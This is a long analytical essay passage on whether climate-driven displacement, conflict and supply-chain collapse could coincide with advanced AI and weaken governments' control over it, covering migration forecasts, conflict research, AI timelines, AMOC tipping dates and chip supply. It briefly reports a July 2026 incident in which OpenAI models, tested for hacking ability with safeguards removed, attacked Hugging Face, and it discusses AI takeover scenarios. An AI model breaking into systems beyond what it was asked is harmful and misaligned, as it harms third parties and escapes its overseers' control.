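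The most often quoted projection of climate migration comes from the World Bank's *Climate Change Could Force 216 Million People to Migrate* (2021), which announced that up to 216 million people in six regions could have to move within their own countries by 2050. *Groundswell Part 2* (Clement, Rigaud and colleagues, 2021) and an earlier volume produced this figure with a model that divides 106 countries into squares about 14 kilometres wide. In the model, people move towards squares with more inhabitants and better prospects, and away from squares where water runs short, crop yields fall or the sea advances. The researchers ran it with and without climate change and counted the difference in where people ended up as climate migration.

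They did this for three scenarios: high emissions with unequal development, high emissions with more inclusive development, and low emissions with unequal development. The 216 million is the top of the range for the first scenario, and the lowest figure in any scenario is 44 million. The Bank's claim that action could reduce climate migration by as much as 80 per cent comes from comparing these two figures. An earlier World Bank note describes such results as a plausible range "rather than precise forecasts".

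The high-emissions scenarios may overstate the totals because they follow RCP 8.5, the pathway that Ord thinks the world has left, although the pathways differ less by 2050 than by 2100. On the other hand, Clement and colleagues consider their totals conservative because the model leaves out the Middle East, small island states, most rich countries and most sudden disasters.

The model behind the 216 million figure covers only movement within countries, so it gives no estimate of how many people would reach Europe or the United States. None of the 216 million would be refugees under international law, which broadly defines a refugee as someone who has fled abroad from persecution. A failed harvest does not normally qualify. Drought also leaves people with less money for long journeys. *The migration response to increasing temperatures* (Cattaneo and Peri, 2016) studied 115 countries between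 1960 and 2000 and found that warming increased emigration from middle-income countries but reduced it from poor ones, probably because people there could no longer afford to leave.

Even 216 million people would be less than 3 per cent of the six regions' population, and they would move over three decades. For comparison, UN demographers projected in 2018 that the world's towns and cities would gain about 2.5 billion people by 2050, through births as well as migration. But the burden would fall unevenly. The share reaches 9 per cent in North Africa, and Bangladesh alone could have 19.9 million climate migrants.

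### What arrivals do to the places that receive them

A city that grows faster than its government planned needs more classrooms, clinics and water pipes immediately, but the newcomers pay taxes later, if at all. Rents rise, and people who cannot pay them build on floodplains or hillsides at the edge of the city. The police may seldom enter these settlements, so gangs or militias settle disputes there. If the government cannot extend its services, it neither taxes nor protects a growing population.

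South Sudan may be a case where displacement has added to conflict. In 2025, more than 256,000 people who had fled from abroad, mostly from Sudan, were living in displacement there. IDMC lists their arrival among the pressures on the country, along with land disputes, the spread of weapons and a disrupted economy. Conflict forced people to move 864,000 times within the country that year, more than three times as many as in 2024. Nobody has separated the effect of the arrivals from that of the other pressures, and the country had already been through a civil war in the previous decade.

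Stronger states have taken in far more people. Turkey hosted about 3.7 million Syrians at the peak, equal to more than 4 per cent of its population. Colombia received nearly 3 million Venezuelans and in 2021 offered them ten-year permits. Germany received more than a million asylum applications in 2015 and 2016 combined, and over a million Ukrainians arrived in 2022. Local officials in all three countries complained of overcrowded schools and scarce housing, often with good reason, but the governments kept collecting taxes and policing their territory.

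Lebanon is a harder case. By its government's estimate, it took in 1.5 million Syrians, at least a fifth of its population. It defaulted on its debts in 2020, and its public services have deteriorated badly since. The refugees put more strain on schools and the electricity supply, but the default followed years of reckless borrowing by the state and the central bank, which would have been ruinous even if no refugees had come.

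The arrival of refugees does not generally lead to war either. Zhou and Shaver (2021), in *Reexamining the Effect of Refugees on Civil Conflict*, mapped refugee settlements around the world between 1990 and 2018. They found no evidence that provinces with refugees had more new conflicts, longer conflicts or more deaths. Earlier research that compared whole countries had found a higher risk of civil war where refugees arrived from a neighbouring state, but refugees often flee to countries that have troubles of their own, which could explain the higher risk.

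The clearest exception is Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. More than a million Rwandans crossed into it in 1994, including the defeated army and militias that had just carried out a genocide, and these forces used the refugee camps as bases. Rwanda invaded in 1996 alongside Zairean rebels, and the government fell within a year. Armed exiles and a foreign army brought about the collapse, but Zaire had already been failing for a long time, and its unpaid soldiers had twice looted the capital earlier in the decade.

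In rich countries, migration is more likely to change which parties govern than to leave the state unable to govern. In 2015, many refugees on their way north landed on some Greek islands, while very few landed on others farther from the Turkish coast. *Waking Up the Golden Dawn* (Dinas, Matakos and colleagues, 2019) used this difference to estimate that the arrivals raised the vote of the neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn by about 2 percentage points, an increase of nearly half over its average share. Longer contact can have the opposite effect. Steinmayr (2021), in *Contact versus Exposure*, found that in Upper Austria, refugees who only passed through a place raised support for the far-right Freedom Party, while those who stayed for months lowered it.

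A party that wins office in this way may attack the courts or dismiss experienced officials, which could weaken oversight of AI companies. The weaker oversight would then result from the government's choices rather than from a lack of state capacity.

### How much climate adds to the risk of conflict

Like the economists, researchers who measure climate's effect on violence mostly compare a place's hot or dry years with its ordinary ones. Lasting features such as poverty or ethnic division therefore cannot explain the difference. To combine studies from different climates, they express the weather in standard deviations, a measure of how much it normally varies in each place. Roughly one year in six is more than one standard deviation hotter than average.

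Much of the debate is about a series of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Their estimates of climate's effect on conflict have shrunk as the evidence has grown. *Quantifying the influence of climate on human conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) drew on 60 studies and found that a shift of one standard deviation towards heat or extreme rainfall raised the frequency of conflict between groups by 14 per cent and of violence between individuals by 4 per cent. *Climate and Conflict* (Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, 2015) put the effect of heat at 11.3 per cent for conflict between groups and 2.4 per cent for violence between individuals.

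The latest round, by Burke, Ferguson and colleagues (2024), in *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict*, covers 80 studies and again found smaller average effects, though still clearly above zero. In *Climate change and conflict*, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel use this result to project a rise of 4.9 to 9.8 per cent in group conflict by 2050. They call the new estimates "somewhat smaller" than the old ones, which may understate the difference. The 2013 paper projected that inhabited places would warm by two to four standard deviations. At 14 per cent more group conflict per standard deviation, that would have meant a rise of 28 to 56 per cent. The gap is large, though the two calculations may assume different amounts of warming.

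The effect of a 10 per cent rise depends on the risk a country starts with. A fairly stable country with, say, a 0.1 per cent chance of civil war in any year would go to 0.11 per cent. A fragile country at 5 per cent would go to 5.5 per cent, which across a dozen such countries would mean one more war about every 17 years. "Group conflict" in these studies also covers much more than civil war, including riots and fights over grazing land, so the threat to governments may not rise by the same 10 per cent.

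The result also depends on the scale of the comparison. *The impacts of climate variability on conflict risk in conflict-prone regions worldwide* divides conflict-prone countries into squares half a degree wide, about 55 kilometres at the equator, and follows them from 2000 to 2019. One standard deviation of extra heat raised the incidence of conflict by only 0.81 per cent, and more extreme rainfall raised it by 2.53 per cent. Comparisons between such small squares can miss fighting that a drought may cause some distance away, for example where herders arrive with their animals.

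Another study design uses El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that changes rainfall across much of the tropics. No country's politics can cause an El Niño, so it serves as a natural experiment. *Civil conflicts are associated with the global climate* (Hsiang, Meng and Cane, 2011) estimated that the yearly risk of a new civil conflict in the affected countries was about 6 per cent in El Niño years, compared with 3 per cent in La Niña years, when the same waters are cool.

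In 2026, a team at Rice University studied 555 armed conflicts between 1950 and 2023, according to Table.Media's *Climate fluctuations* (2026). Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* reports that they again found more conflict during El Niño. The risk rose once drought passed certain thresholds, rather than steadily with the drought's severity, and this pattern changed with the size of the areas compared. If the thresholds are real, average effects understate how much an extreme year could raise the risk of conflict. Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified* stresses that the effects differ from region to region.

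Like most of the economic estimates, these studies are based on past weather, whereas warming is a lasting change. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Climate and Conflict* (2025) notes that only a few studies have looked at long-term shifts. The studies could overstate the harm if people adapt to gradual change, or understate it if a series of bad years uses up people's savings.

Because published studies disagree so much, Mach, Kraan and colleagues brought together eleven of the most cited researchers in the field, including some who had publicly contradicted one another, for *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019). Each was interviewed for six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days. Their best estimates of how much of the risk of armed conflict within countries climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3 to 20 per cent.

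The experts also ranked sixteen causes of conflict. They judged four particularly influential: low economic development, low state capacity, inequality between groups and a recent history of violence. They ranked climate near the bottom and were less certain about its influence than about that of any other factor. They also judged that the top four causes had been fairly insensitive to climate so far. This is a problem for the argument about AI, which depends on climate damage reducing state capacity.

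### Whether scarcity is a reason to fight

The economist Christopher Blattman, who wrote *Why We Fight* (2022), doubts that scarcity explains wars at all. People always compete for scarce things, often bitterly, but fighting destroys so much that both sides would normally do better with a deal. Even with less water, the two sides can still divide what is left.

A little algebra shows the force of this. Suppose two groups, A and B, dispute some pasture. A would win a fight with probability p, and fighting would cost each side c, both measured as shares of the pasture's value. By fighting, A can expect p − c and B can expect 1 − p − c. A peaceful division that gives A the share x is better for both whenever

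p − c < x < p + c.

If the two are evenly matched and c is 10 per cent, any division that gives A between 40 and 60 per cent is better for both than fighting. The formula does not include the amount of grass, so having less of it is not in itself a reason for war.

But scarcity can change the other quantities. Say the groups have always shared the pasture equally, and a drought kills most of B's cattle, which B would have sold to buy rifles. A's chance of winning rises to 70 per cent, and both groups now prefer a division to fighting only if it gives A between 60 and 80 per cent, which the equal split does not. B could offer more, but may fear that A will use the gain to grow stronger and demand still more next year. Drought can also reduce c, what each side loses by fighting, because a young man with no harvest to bring in gives up little by joining a militia. A smaller c narrows the range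 of divisions both groups would accept. Mach and colleagues list both mechanisms, easier recruitment and failed bargaining, among the ways a climate shock could lead to violence.

The reply works best where there is no court, police force or trusted mediator to enforce a new agreement. Between established states, the record supports Blattman. India and Pakistan signed a treaty to share the Indus in 1960, and it stayed in force through three later wars. India suspended it in April 2025, but over a terrorist attack, not because the river had run dry. Blattman accepts that the evidence linking climate to conflict is stronger than the evidence for water wars. This puzzles him, because bad weather should not prevent a bargain for years. The argument in Ren's forum post, which runs from climate-driven conflict to autonomous weapons and then to AI, depends on this kind of long, organised war.

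### Drought and the war in Syria

Syria is the most cited case, and it seems to include every step by which displacement and conflict could bring down a state. In 2010 its government was repressive but functioning. A severe drought had emptied parts of the countryside, protests began in 2011, and the state lost much of its territory in the civil war that followed.

Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues (2015) made the best-known version of the argument in *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent and implications of the recent Syrian drought*. The drought of 2007 to 2010 was the worst three-year drought on record, and they attributed its severity partly to human influence on the climate. Crops failed and herds died in north-eastern Syria. As many as 1.5 million people moved to the edges of cities that had already taken in over a million refugees from Iraq. The government neglected these crowded districts,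 and unrest grew there.

Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017), in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited*, disputed each step. They did not think the rainfall records clearly showed a human influence on the drought. They traced the figure of 1.5 million migrants to weak sources and thought 40,000 to 60,000 families, or a few hundred thousand people, more likely. They argued that many of these people left because of government policy, such as a 2008 cut in fuel subsidies that overnight more than tripled the price of the diesel farmers used to pump water. Above all, they found no good evidence that the migrants had started or led the protests. Kelley and colleagues replied that they had only ever called the drought a contributing factor.

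The two sides disagree more about the early steps than the evidence warrants. *Climate change as a driver of armed conflict* (2026), a review by the political scientists Nina von Uexkull and Halvard Buhaug for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, accepts that the drought was the worst on record and that farming communities moved to the cities in large numbers. But it agrees with Selby on the last step, finding little evidence that drought or displacement mattered much in mobilising the protesters, whose demands were political and resembled those in other Arab countries that year. In Daraa, where the first large protests took place, people were angry that the security police had detained and tortured schoolboys over graffiti.

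Comparing Syria with other countries also weakens the case for blaming the drought. Parts of Iraq and Turkey were dry in the same years and had no such uprising, while Tunisia, Egypt and Libya had uprisings without such a drought. In Syria, the government shot at protesters, some soldiers deserted, and opponents took up arms. The drought may have made some Syrians poorer and more willing to protest, but it does not explain why the protests became a war.

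### Fragile states and strong ones

Von Uexkull and Buhaug draw the same distinction for the field as a whole. They have high confidence that climate shocks alone have limited influence on conflict in present-day societies. They have medium confidence that these shocks intensify existing conflicts more than they start new ones, and that they affect local violence, such as fights between villages, more than major civil wars. Evidence that climate-driven migration leads to conflict is limited, except in pastoral regions such as the Sahel, where herders and farmers need the same land. Both authors were also among the eleven experts Mach and colleagues interviewed, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

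Capable governments can weaken the link between weather and violence. Burke and colleagues describe a scheme in India that guarantees paid work to rural households. Before the scheme reached a district, a poor monsoon tended to bring more violence in the long-running Maoist rebellion, and afterwards the connection was weaker. Irrigation also weakened the link in Indonesia. In the Sahel, drought leads to fewer clashes between herders and farmers where herders have more representation in the national government. In Mexico, cash payments to poor families weakened the effect of heat on murders, but the effect returned to its old level within five years.

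Strong states still fail locally. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, more than a million people left their homes along the Gulf coast, some of the city's police deserted, and enough troops and supplies took days to arrive. But the rest of the American government was intact and could send them. It is hard to find a modern case in which displacement or climate-related violence brought down a state with comparable reserves.

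Past experience may be a poor guide to what happens at higher temperatures, because most of the data come from the decades since 1945, when the world was cooler than it is now. The experts in the 2019 study estimated a 13 per cent chance that climate change would substantially increase the risk of conflict at 2°C of warming, and a 26 per cent chance at 4°C. Individual answers for 4°C ranged from 10 to 50 per cent. These estimates are for societies as rich and as well governed as today's, so faster development would presumably lower them and a long economic decline would raise them.

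These conflicts are also wars within countries. A war between the countries that build AI would probably matter more for the control of AI than many local wars. The Joint Research Centre mentions disputes over shared rivers and Arctic resources as possible causes of future wars between states, but with low confidence. The United States and China share no river, and their most dangerous dispute, over Taiwan, has little to do with the climate.

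## Whether severe climate damage and advanced AI would coincide

Climate damage can weaken a government's control over advanced AI only if the AI already exists or arrives while the damage lasts. In most forecasts, advanced AI arrives decades before the worst of the damage. Damage severe enough to make governments collapse might also cut off the chips and electricity needed to train or run advanced AI.

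### When advanced AI might arrive

Of the prominent forecasts, the AI Futures Project's has the shortest timeline. This research group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would get more from automated researchers alone than from the best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which is close to what "advanced AI" means here.

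The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that replaces software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Then METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80 per cent of the speed-up. Under the AI Futures Project's model, the chance of so much acceleration by November had been less than 4 per cent.

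Perhaps one report should not count for so much. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and a forecast that moves years earlier within three months could move later again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

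In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, was that the first general AI system would arrive in November 2030. The middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036. To count, a system must pass as human in a two-hour interrogation and assemble a model car with robotic limbs, among other tests. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind, but also too loose because a system could meet it without being able to work on a long project or produce a new scientific idea. 80,000 Hours also suspects that people unusually interested in AI make most of the forecasts.

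The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

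Some of the gap between 2030 and 2050 comes from the panel's demanding definition, but recent results suggest that the panel is also too cautious. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, while experts had underestimated it less. In the institute's own survey, the panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of three to four hours 80 per cent of the time. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured a model at just over three hours. This is a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, though it is hard to say by how much, because software tasks are a small part of what the definition covers.

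### When the damage might become severe

Climate damage grows with temperature, so it has no single start date. For example, simultaneous crop failures in the major maize exporters become a real risk at about 2°C of warming, which the world would reach around the middle of the century at plausible rates of warming. Governments could face bad shocks before then, but these would mostly be droughts, floods and price rises of the kind that capable states have already survived.

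Some damage could instead come from a tipping point, a threshold beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is the most important case here because its collapse would greatly harm rich countries. The AMOC is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north from the tropics. The water cools in the North Atlantic, becomes denser, sinks and flows back south. Fresh water from Greenland's melting ice makes the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. If the circulation stopped, northern Europe would become far colder and southern Europe would suffer extreme droughts. Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* reports that the land available for wheat and maize would also shrink by more than half.

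Climate models' projections of how much the AMOC will weaken this century range from not at all to about 65 per cent. In a study in *Science Advances* in April 2026, Valentin Portmann of the French institute Inria and colleagues compared the models with measurements, including the temperature and saltiness of the Atlantic's surface, and concluded that the AMOC will weaken by roughly half by 2100. Stefan Rahmstorf of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who has studied the current for 35 years, fears that it could pass the point of no return around mid-century, according to Antena 3's *Descoperire îngrijorătoare*. But Laura Jackson of the British Met Office told Live Science that which projections are most likely is an open question.

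Even if Rahmstorf is right, passing the point of no return would not bring the damage at once. tportal's *Zbogom blagoj europskoj klimi* describes 21 simulations in which an average of 84 years separated the critical point from the ocean current's full collapse. The earliest collapse came in about 2060. The same simulations gave a 10 to 23 per cent chance that collapse is already unavoidable, depending on emissions and on how fast Greenland melts. The argument about AI depends on when the damage occurs, because crossing the threshold would not immediately reduce government revenue.

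*Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) also gives a date of about 2060, but for the start of a collapse, at around 2.5°C of warming. An earlier estimate was 4°C. The researchers stress that the speed of warming matters as well as the temperature, because the current may fail to adjust to fast warming when it could have survived the same amount of warming at a slower pace. Their date assumes warming of nearly 0.3°C per decade. If warming instead rose in a straight line to 2.8°C in 2100, roughly where current policies lead, it would pass 2.5°C only in the 2080s.

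Nobody can yet attach a reliable probability to any of these dates. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the circulation collapsed in two of ten runs of the same model, which suggests a probability of 20 per cent. But with only ten runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 3 to 56 per cent, even assuming the model is right. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a trial of using AI to help scientists review evidence, reports low confidence in the timing of a collapse and cites a study in which the delay after the threshold could be as long as 1,300 years.

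### The two sets of dates together

A LessWrong post puts AGI and climate tipping points on one timeline. Its AGI dates come from an earlier Metaculus forecast, with a median of 2033 and a middle half from 2028 to 2045. For each tipping point, the author looked for the earliest date in the literature at which people might first feel the effects. The author calls the period for the AMOC, 2037 to 2055, particularly speculative. AGI probably comes first even on these early climate dates, and the case is stronger because more typical dates would put the damage later still. The Metaculus median has also moved about two years earlier since then.

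Other tipping points in the post are slower. The West Antarctic ice sheet may become unstable fairly soon but would take a very long time to melt, and the Amazon forest would die back over decades or more than a century. The author worries most about termination shock. Governments might cool the planet for decades by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere while emissions continued. If a war or pandemic then stopped the spraying, the masked warming would return very quickly. Termination shock is also decades away, because nobody has begun such a programme and a short one would mask little warming.

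The post does describe one way climate damage could matter early. A weakening AMOC could preoccupy European governments for decades, much as Brexit preoccupied Britain's. If AI progress were slow, this could happen while countries were racing to build the best systems. The post also points out that a smaller disaster could set off a crisis between great powers at any time.

Whether it matters if severe climate damage or advanced AI comes first depends on how long advanced AI stays dangerous. Suppose it arrives in 2030, and by 2040 people have either lost control of it or found a dependable way to keep control. A collapse in 2060 would then be too late to change the outcome. But if every new generation of systems brings new dangers, the risky period will continue and eventually overlap with any severe climate damage.

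A rough calculation shows how much the overlap depends on how long advanced AI stays dangerous after it arrives. Suppose severe climate damage begins in 2060. If AI stays dangerous for ten years, the two overlap only if it arrives after 2050. On the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, the chance that it arrives between then and 2100 is 40 per cent, half of the 80 per cent chance that it arrives at any time before 2100. On Metaculus's figures, the chance is well under 25 per cent, since three quarters of the probability falls before the end of 2036. If AI stays dangerous for thirty years, it only has to arrive after 2030, and the chance rises to between 60 and 80 per cent on the institute's figures and around half on Metaculus's. If AI arrives in 2027, a thirty-year period of danger would end in 2057, three years before the severe damage begins.

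The 2060 start date is a placeholder, and some places will have bad years sooner. But the governments that matter most for AI are among those best able to withstand such years, so an earlier date for severe damage in Somalia, for example, would barely change the result.

### If the sceptics are right about AGI

Severe climate damage and advanced AI would overlap more if AGI is a long way off, and some researchers think it is. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, say there is no basis for expecting companies to build AGI soon. Much of their argument is against a paper by Alan Chan and co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Chan's paper predicts that AI research will be fully automated by 2028 and that AI will then improve itself very fast.

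Hattiangadi and her colleagues reply that progress in AI needs many improvements, such as in hardware, training data and model design, and that a delay in any of them could hold back the rest. Progress may also need discoveries in cognitive science that nobody has made. They say that no one can give a precise route to AGI, so companies are relying on AI systems to find it. They see no evidence that AI systems are likely to do so, because being able to write and debug code falls far short of knowing how to build a mind more intelligent than one's own.

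They are also not persuaded by the incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. In their view, the models did not rebel, because they have no intentions. OpenAI trained the models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and supervised them too little, and the models completed a task in a way nobody wanted.

The bottleneck argument is a good reason to distrust a forecast of a particular year. The claim that people cannot build what they do not understand is weaker. Engineers developed much of modern AI by trial and error and still can't fully explain why it works so well, and automated research would let them run many more trials. A system also doesn't need intentions in the human sense to do harm. Hugging Face would have suffered the same break-in whether or not the system had them. Todd's scores also count against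 the sceptics, because people who expected slow progress have mostly been wrong in the past eighteen months.

But even if the sceptics are right that AGI will come late, it does not follow that the chance of an AI catastrophe is minuscule, as they conclude. Late AGI would arrive in a hotter world. On current policies, warming would be well above 2°C in 2070. A government that had spent decades building sea walls and coping with failed harvests would be at its weakest when it first faced advanced AI.

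Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive can differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a large survey of AI researchers, using answers that the research group AI Impacts collected in late 2024. The respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. The two questions sound nearly the same, and the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Advanced AI would arrive before most of the severe climate damage if it came in 2042, but long after the damage had begun if it came in 2098.

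The later advanced AI arrives, the more likely it is to coincide with severe climate damage, but only up to a point, because a longer delay also gives collapse more time to prevent AI from being developed at all. A short deliberate pause would make little difference. At 0.27°C per decade, the world would warm by about 0.14°C during a five-year pause, so the risk of overlap is a poor reason to oppose one.

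Hattiangadi and her colleagues fear that building AI might also increase the overlap by bringing climate damage forward. They expect AI to account for 3 per cent of global energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the increase. This would do real harm, but 3 per cent of consumption is unlikely to make severe damage arrive much sooner.

### What AI needs to keep going

Even if severe climate damage and advanced AI arrived in the same decades, the damage could prevent the AI from being developed. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors, and the companies that make them depend on suppliers in many countries. TSMC manufactures nearly all the processors used by frontier developers outside China, mostly in Taiwan. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on these chips. Three companies, two of them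 South Korean, produce almost all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. An advanced chip spends three months or more in the factory and goes through over a thousand steps, so a power cut lasting a fraction of a second can ruin weeks of work.

The factories also need very pure water and many materials. Silicon for chips, for example, is melted in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, most of which comes from around one small town in North Carolina. Data centres need cooling and an uninterrupted supply of electricity, which for the largest is hundreds of megawatts.

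Skilled workers may be the hardest input to replace. In 2023 TSMC announced that its first factory in Arizona would open about a year late because it could not find enough of them, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan to install the equipment. The shortage occurred even though the United States was rich, at peace, and offering billions of dollars of public money. A society that lost its specialists to hunger or emigration would have great difficulty training new ones from manuals.

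Forecasters already account for some of these limits. Isshiki reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model included electricity shortages, slow data centre construction and limited chip supply. At the time, the group's typical dates were 2031 for automated coding and 2034 for superintelligence. It has since moved its forecasts much earlier, but it assumes in them that the factories keep working.

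### How long past disruptions lasted

Taiwan's 2021 drought is the best-known test. No typhoon made landfall on the island in 2020, for the first time in more than fifty years, and by spring some reservoirs were nearly empty. The government had stopped irrigating tens of thousands of hectares of farmland and compensated the farmers. In April it cut off piped water for two days a week in parts of central Taiwan and told large industrial users there to use 15 per cent less. The chipmaker TSMC recycled more water and hired tanker lorries. Rain returned around the end of May. The company reported no significant effect on production, and its sales in the second quarter were about 3 per cent higher than in the first.

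The chip industry survived largely because the state could order farmers to go without water, compensate them, and rely on them to comply. A government that had lost this ability might have had to choose between idle factories and rural riots.

In September 2024, Hurricane Helene dropped around two feet of rain on Spruce Pine, the North Carolina town that supplies the pure quartz. World Weather Attribution estimated that climate change had made the storm's rainfall about 10 per cent heavier. Both mining companies there stopped work, and floods damaged nearby roads, railway and power lines. Sibelco, one of the two, resumed production and shipments about two weeks later, though not yet at full capacity. Crucible makers had stocks of quartz, and no chip factory is known to have stopped for lack of it.

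Bad weather has done more harm when it disrupted the factories themselves. During a severe cold spell in February 2021, the local utility cut power to Samsung's chip plant in Austin, Texas, for a few days. Samsung needed until about the end of March to bring output close to normal, and lost roughly $300 million. How far climate change contributes to such cold spells is disputed, but the case shows how slowly a chip plant can recover from a power cut.

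The longest of these disruptions was in Thailand in 2011, when floods covered the industrial estates that made around two fifths of the world's hard drives. Worldwide shipments fell by more than a quarter in the last three months of the year, and prices for many models roughly doubled. The industry recovered around the middle of 2012. Similar damage to TSMC's most advanced factories would probably disrupt supply for longer, because few other companies could make the same chips.

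Disruptions to data centres themselves have so far been briefer. When London reached 40°C in July 2022, cooling systems failed at sites that Google and Oracle used, and both companies had to shut equipment down. They restored most services within about a day.

War has also interrupted supplies. Ukraine produced around half of the neon that chip makers use in their lasers, and its two main producers stopped operating after Russia invaded in 2022. The price rose many times over. Chip makers kept their factories open by using up stocks, recycling gas and finding new suppliers, many of them in China.

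These cases suggest that a single disaster delays AI by weeks or months. They are much weaker evidence about general collapse, because recovery always relied on places the disaster had not touched. Lorries reached Spruce Pine from the rest of North Carolina, and the buyers of Ukrainian neon could turn to China. If several suppliers failed in the same year and their governments had no money for repairs, the delays would add up, and some companies might never reopen.

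### Local collapse, a broken world and global collapse

A local collapse in a poor country would hardly slow AI development. Companies can usually find another source for what such a country exports, and exports often continue through a war. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which is used in batteries and, in tiny amounts, in chips. Its mines kept exporting through years of fighting in the country's east. The longest recent interruption came in 2025, when the government stopped exports for months to raise the price.

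A collapse would have a different effect if it happened in one of the few places that chip production depends on. Most of those places are rich and well governed, so climate damage alone is unlikely to make them collapse. A collapse of the AMOC is an unusual case because it would do the most damage in northern Europe, where ASML builds its chipmaking machines with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. The Netherlands would face colder winters, and Antena 3 reports that seas around the Atlantic would rise by 50 to 100 centimetres. Even then, ASML would have decades to move, and its customers would have strong reasons to pay for the move.

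In the broken world described by Steel and colleagues, where only some governments survive, new chips would be very hard to get. Suppose making them requires ten essential inputs, each with a 90 per cent chance of remaining available. If those chances are independent, the chance of having all ten is only about 35 per cent. Companies would find some substitutes, and suppliers would tend to survive or fail together. Both effects would raise that figure, but 90 per cent is an optimistic estimate for each input when whole nations are failing.

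A large country could try to produce everything needed for AI domestically. China has spent years building its own chip industry, partly because American export controls deny it the best foreign equipment, and it has made a lot of progress, though its chips still lag behind TSMC's. A surviving bloc with its own mines, power stations and chip factories could therefore continue developing AI. But a government able to keep all of those running would also have the money and staff to supervise the developers. If it chose not to, climate damage would have little to do with that failure.

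The argument that climate-driven collapse would make an AI takeover more likely is stronger if advanced AI arrives somewhat before the collapse. Survivors would then inherit the AI and the machines to run it. If the supply chain failed first, the shortage of chips would probably prevent advanced AI from being developed for as long as the disorder lasted.

A global collapse would end AI development unless an AI could run the mines, power stations and chip plants without people. An AI with that much control over the physical economy would already be close to a takeover.

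### Whether governments would save the data centres first

One objection to these comparisons is that governments would give AI priority over almost everything else, rather than treating it as just another industry. During a drought in 2021, Taiwan gave chipmakers priority over rice farmers for water. Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. Armies that rely on AI would also press hard to keep it supplied. Most large data centres also have diesel generators with fuel for a day or more.

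Data centres are less certain to get priority for electricity when households would lose out. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users of electricity, such as data centres, to accept disconnection when the grid is close to failing, so that homes and hospitals can stay connected. Voters elsewhere are likely to want the same during a heatwave. Protecting a data centre also does not protect the factories that supply it, many of which are abroad. The US government could send soldiers to guard a power station in Virginia, but it could not send them to repair a memory-chip factory in South Korea.

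To the extent that the reply is right, it supports the climate argument. AI running on protected power while courts, tax offices and laboratories go without is close to the danger that argument describes. This could happen during a long, partial decline in a country rich enough to choose what it saves, but much less easily during a sudden collapse.

Existing models would also outlast the factories. A trained model is a set of files that fits on a few ordinary drives, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer. Even a very large model can run on one or a few servers, each drawing about as much power as several electric heaters. A generator or a modest solar installation could supply that if the national grid failed.

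The hardware would wear out slowly. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. That rate is equivalent to faults in around 9 per cent of the processors a year. If every fault were permanent and nobody could buy replacements, 62 per cent of the processors would still work after five years and 39 per cent after ten. Engineers can often restart a faulty processor, so the true losses might be smaller if engineers, spare fans and clean air for cooling were still available.

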